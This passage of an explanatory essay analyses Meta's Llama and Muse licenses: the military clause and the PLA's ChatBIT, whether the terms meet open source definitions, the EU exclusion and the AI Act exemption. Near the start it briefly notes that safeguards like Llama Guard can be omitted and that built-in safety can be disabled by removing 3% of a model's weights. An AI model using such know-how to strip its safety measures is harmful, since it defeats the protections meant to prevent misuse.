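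The military clause probably held back the armed forces Meta was willing to help more than those it was not, which is a rather perverse result. Henderson and Lemley describe a similar problem in research. The Llama 3.2 policy forbids removing safety measures, with no exception for testing the model's safety. Conscientious researchers may therefore avoid useful work, while people with bad intentions remove the measures anyway.

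The proposed alternatives would not have stopped ChatBIT either. RSIS recommends technical safeguards such as Llama Guard, a Meta tool that detects potentially harmful outputs, but a developer who has the weights can leave the tool out. Safeguards inside the model are not much better, since Henderson and Lemley cite research in which removing 3% of a model's weights disabled them. They would prefer legislators to ban harmful uses directly. Unlike contracts, such laws would apply to people who never accepted a license, but an American law would have no more power over the PLA than an American court has.

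Meta could have made Llama harder to get by keeping the weights private, but even this might not have kept the PLA from using American AI. William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Reuters that there seemed to be no way to keep China "out of the cookie jar". Haver judges that the PLA and China's defense industry have very likely built intelligence tools with models from OpenAI as well as Meta, although OpenAI keeps the weights of its main models private.

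Withholding Llama would achieve even less now. Haver finds that the PLA very likely adopted models from the Chinese company DeepSeek rapidly in early 2025, and by December 2026 the leading open-weight models were Chinese. The PLA therefore has stronger alternatives to Llama. The ban could have made more difference in 2023 and 2024, when, according to Cheung, Llama was a preferred starting point for Chinese military and security projects. It is still unclear how much the PLA gained from those projects. Haver warns that people who develop or sell such tools have an incentive to exaggerate how well they work.

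### Did the Reuters report prompt Meta's exception?

Reuters published its report on a Friday, and Meta announced the exception for US defense agencies the following Monday. No source establishes that the report led to the announcement, though the timing makes it look like damage control. Much of the arrangement was clearly older, since military staff were already using Defense Llama and Meta is very unlikely to have recruited 14 partners over a weekend. Meta knew the story was coming, because it had answered Reuters' questions, so the report could still have affected when Meta made the announcement or how much Clegg wrote about competition with China.

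## Is the Llama 3 license open source?

The Llama 3 license is not open source under the definition that most open source organizations use. The Open Source Initiative, a US nonprofit that reviews software licenses, maintains this Open Source Definition, and a license must meet all ten of its criteria. The fifth forbids discrimination against persons or groups, and the sixth forbids discrimination against fields of endeavor, meaning particular kinds of use.

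The Free Software Foundation, an older nonprofit, has a similar test. It calls a program free if users have four freedoms, the first of which, Freedom 0, is the freedom to run the program for any purpose. "Free" refers to liberty, not price, so Llama isn't free in this sense just because Meta charges nothing for it.

### Which terms fail the test?

The 700 million rule fails point 5 because it treats the largest companies differently from everyone else. The Open Source Initiative's *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* (2023) raised this objection to the Llama 2 license, and Meta kept the rule for Llama 3. The Initiative objected only to Meta calling such a license "open source", not to its wish to keep Llama from competitors. The rule fails even though it affects very few companies, because the definition makes no exception for small groups or rich ones.

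The acceptable use policy fails point 6 and freedom 0. The ban on operating critical infrastructure would be enough by itself, and so would the military clause, even if it is read narrowly as forbidding only dangerous military work.

The April 2024 license bans using outputs to improve other language models, which rules out another field of endeavor. Meta lifted that ban for Llama 3.1, but the license was still not open source because the other two problems remained.

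The attribution duties don't change the answer. Open source licenses routinely require users to keep copyright notices, and the Initiative has approved at least one, the Common Public Attribution License, that lets a developer require an on-screen credit. The naming rule is more unusual. Point 4 of the definition allows a license to require a different name for modified versions, so that nobody mistakes them for the original, but Meta requires their names to begin with the same word as the original's. If Meta deleted the 700 million rule and the use policy, people might well argue about whether the naming rule was acceptable. The Initiative mentioned neither duty in its objections.

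### Why not allow a ban on harmful uses?

The Initiative mainly argues that nobody can know in advance what a technology will be good for. Linux, an open source operating system, ended up in medical devices, airplanes and rockets because its license never limited it to the uses its developers had imagined. Meta's policy restricts the use of Llama in fields such as controlled substances and critical infrastructure, where the Initiative thinks AI could be highly beneficial. For example, the Burlington electric company is not allowed to use Llama to manage its grid, even if that would prevent blackouts.

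The Initiative also objects to requiring users to obey the law. Laws differ between countries, and some are unjust. If a journalist uses Llama to draft an article criticizing the government in a country where that is a crime, the journalist breaks the local law and, on a literal reading, Meta's policy too.

In January 2025, the Free Software Foundation said of the Llama 3.1 license that "this is not a free software license and you should not use it", as quoted in Slashdot's *FSF* (2025). The advice extends to any software that others release under the license. The Foundation objected that Meta was taking on powers that belong to elected legislatures. On this view, if a use is bad enough to forbid, a government should forbid it for everyone, through a process citizens can influence.

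That is a good argument about who should make the rules, but it is less helpful where no law exists yet, and a developer releasing a model today may reasonably not want to wait for one. A reader in the Slashdot discussion suggested that the restrictions serve a more self-interested purpose by letting Meta tell a court that it never authorized a bully or a harasser to use its model. Another replied that the indemnity and the duty to obey the law already protect Meta. They protect it only partly, because someone with no money can't pay an indemnity.

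The Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* (2025) extended the 2023 verdict to the Llama 3 family. It endorsed the Foundation's evaluation and found that the licenses fail freedom 0 and points 5 and 6. It also accused Meta of "open washing", or advertising something as open when it isn't.

### Do the licenses exclude Europeans?

Meta's exclusion of people in the European Union covers only multimodal models, starting with Llama 3.2. The Initiative's 2025 claim that the newer licenses exclude "any persons in the European Union from using the model without explanation" was therefore much too broad. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 are text models, and their terms contain no such exclusion. For Llama 3.2, the exclusion is in the use policy, not the license. The Llama 3.2 license names Meta's Irish subsidiary as the licensor for people in the European Economic Area, which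 would be pointless if none of them could have a license.

Meta's FAQ explains that the exclusion depends on where the licensee is based. An American company may sell Europeans a product that contains a multimodal Llama model, and developers in its Paris office may help build it. A French company may not develop such a product, even if it belongs to the same corporate group as the American one. Someone who lives in Paris and works directly for the American company may use the model at work, but not for a hobby project.

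The clause itself includes no reason, but Meta told Axios in July 2024 that it would withhold multimodal models from the EU because European regulation was unpredictable.

The Open Source Initiative's claim became more accurate in April 2025, when Meta released Llama 4, because all the Llama 4 models are multimodal. A commenter on the Initiative's forum quoted the new clause, which withholds the license from individuals "domiciled in" the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. The Initiative's mistake does not change its conclusion, because even the narrower exclusion in Llama 3.2 discriminates against a group of people.

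### Does Meta also have to release the training data?

The license determines what people may do with what Meta has released, but not whether Meta has released enough for Llama 3 to count as open source. Programmers need an ordinary program's source code, the human-readable text it is written in, to study or change it. A language model has no exact equivalent because nobody can read its weights like source code, so some people argue that an open source model must come with its training data and training code.

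The Open Source AI Definition, which the Initiative published in October 2024, requires developers to release the weights, the code for training and running the model, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers don't always have to release the data, which some open source advocates consider too lenient. Llama 3 would not meet the definition even so, because Meta has published neither the complete training code nor a detailed account of its data sources.

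But Llama 3 would not be open source even if Meta released its training data. The Open Source Initiative correctly pointed out that there is no need to apply the new AI definition to Llama 3. If Meta published every document it trained on, a company with a billion users would still need Meta's permission to use the model. The Initiative had also rejected the Llama 2 license more than a year before the AI definition existed, so people who think the definition is badly designed can still agree that Llama is not open source.

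### What is Meta's defense?

Mark Zuckerberg made Meta's case for open source AI in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a letter that accompanied Llama 3.1 in July 2024. He argued that developers want to fine-tune their own models, keep their data on their own machines, and avoid depending on a vendor that could change its terms. Meta wanted the same independence after years of building apps under Apple's rules. Zuckerberg expected open models to overtake closed ones, as Linux overtook commercial versions of Unix, and thought they would be safer because more people could examine them.

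Most of this is an argument for publishing weights, and it applies to Llama whatever its license is called. The point about independence fits Llama less well, because Meta can terminate the license for any breach and may be able to change what counts as one. A reader on Slashdot cited an article warning that Meta could update the use policy at any time. The license incorporates the policy by giving its web address, and the policy says its most recent copy is there. Neither document makes clear whether a later version would bind someone who accepted an earlier one. Meta doesn't seem to have used the policy this way, but a developer who worries about changing terms would be better off with a standard license.

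Meta has also questioned the test, telling The Verge in October 2024 that older definitions of open source do not capture the complexity of AI models. The objection has some merit, and the Open Source Initiative had conceded in 2023 that a language model combines several different kinds of resources. But this complexity mainly makes it harder to decide what a developer must release. Discrimination against large companies is no harder to recognize in a language model's license than in a word processor's.

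The safety argument is stronger. Meta says in its FAQ that the license balances open access with protections against misuse. Someone could reasonably think that a powerful model should come with restrictions, and that the Open Source Definition is too rigid because it allows none. That would justify choosing a license that isn't open source, but not calling it open source. Safety also doesn't explain the 700 million rule, since a company with 800 million users is no more likely to build a weapon than one with 600 million.

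Meta describes Llama inconsistently. In January 2025 the Llama website advertised "open-source AI models", according to a Slashdot reader who quoted it. The FAQ includes the question "Are Llama models open source?", but Meta does not answer yes or no. It accurately describes the license as "bespoke" and commercial.

### What depends on the label?

The open source label saves developers work. Once a company's lawyers have approved a standard open source license, the company can use anything released under it without negotiating or reading new terms. But a careful company has to check Llama's license again for every version.

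The label can also have legal consequences in Europe. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation for regulators and businesses that build on the models. Article 53 exempts models from this requirement if they have a free and open source license and their weights and certain other information are public. Providers of exempt models must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to Kitson (2026) in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

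Llama 3 probably doesn't qualify for the EU AI Act's open source exemption. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission listed restrictions based on the number of users among the terms that disqualify a license, and Llama 3's 700 million user rule is such a restriction. The Act also presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 for the largest Llama 3.1 model, the 405B. That model would probably lose the exemption even under a standard open source license, but changing the license could make a difference for the smaller models.

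### Are Meta's 2026 licenses open source?

Meta released its first Muse Spark model as a closed product in April 2026. In August it announced a renewed focus on open-weight models (Ars Technica, *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot*, 2026), and it has since released two under very different terms. The table compares them with Llama 3.1. The terms for Muse Spark Open come from Riley's *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (2026).

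| | Llama 3.1 (July 2024) | Muse Glimmer (August 2026) | Muse Spark Open (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| License | Llama 3.1 Community License | Apache 2.0 | Muse Model License |
| Who needs a separate deal | Companies with over 700 million monthly users before the release | Nobody | Companies that sell the model as a hosted service and have over $20 million in annual revenue |
| Military use | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
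| Critical infrastructure | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Required display | "Built with Llama" | None | "Built with Muse Spark Open" |
| Open source license? | No | Yes | No |

Apache 2.0 has no user cap, use policy or military clause, so it gives the Chinese and American armed forces the same rights to Muse Glimmer, as point 5 requires. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the model's description on Hugging Face, mentions a "Usage Policy" but has only the word "link" in brackets where the link should be. Apache 2.0 does not incorporate such a policy, so breaking the policy would presumably not end anyone's license. The description also recommends using the model to generate training data, which Meta had forbidden with Llama 3. Under Apache 2.0, developers can name the resulting models whatever they like.

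Whether Muse Glimmer itself is open source depends on how much Meta must disclose about its training data. *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026) reports that Amanda Brock, who runs the British open technology organization OpenUK, praised the model's "true open source licence" but did not consider the model fully open source, because Meta kept the training data and code private. Meta describes the data only in broad categories, such as public data and information from its own products. Muse Glimmer therefore passes the test that Llama 3 fails, but it almost certainly does not meet the Open Source AI Definition.

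Muse Spark Open is closer to Llama. Riley mentions no cap on users, and developers pay nothing to adapt the model or build it into their software. The revenue rule affects different companies. A bank with billions in revenue could apparently run the model for its own staff without asking Meta, while a small cloud company with $25 million in revenue could not sell access to it. This discriminates against one kind of business, and the military ban restricts a field of use, so the license is not open source, for much the same reasons as Llama's. Meta's wording has improved, though. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) calls the model "open-weight" and acknowledges the license's "limited commercial terms".

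Muse Spark Open's license requires some companies to negotiate a separate commercial deal, so it is unlikely to count as free and open source under the Commission's guidelines. This casts doubt on the claim in Kitson's article that the model is a way to take advantage of the AI Act's exemptions. Muse Glimmer is a much better candidate for them. Meta has kept its more advanced Muse Wonder model closed. Its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons.
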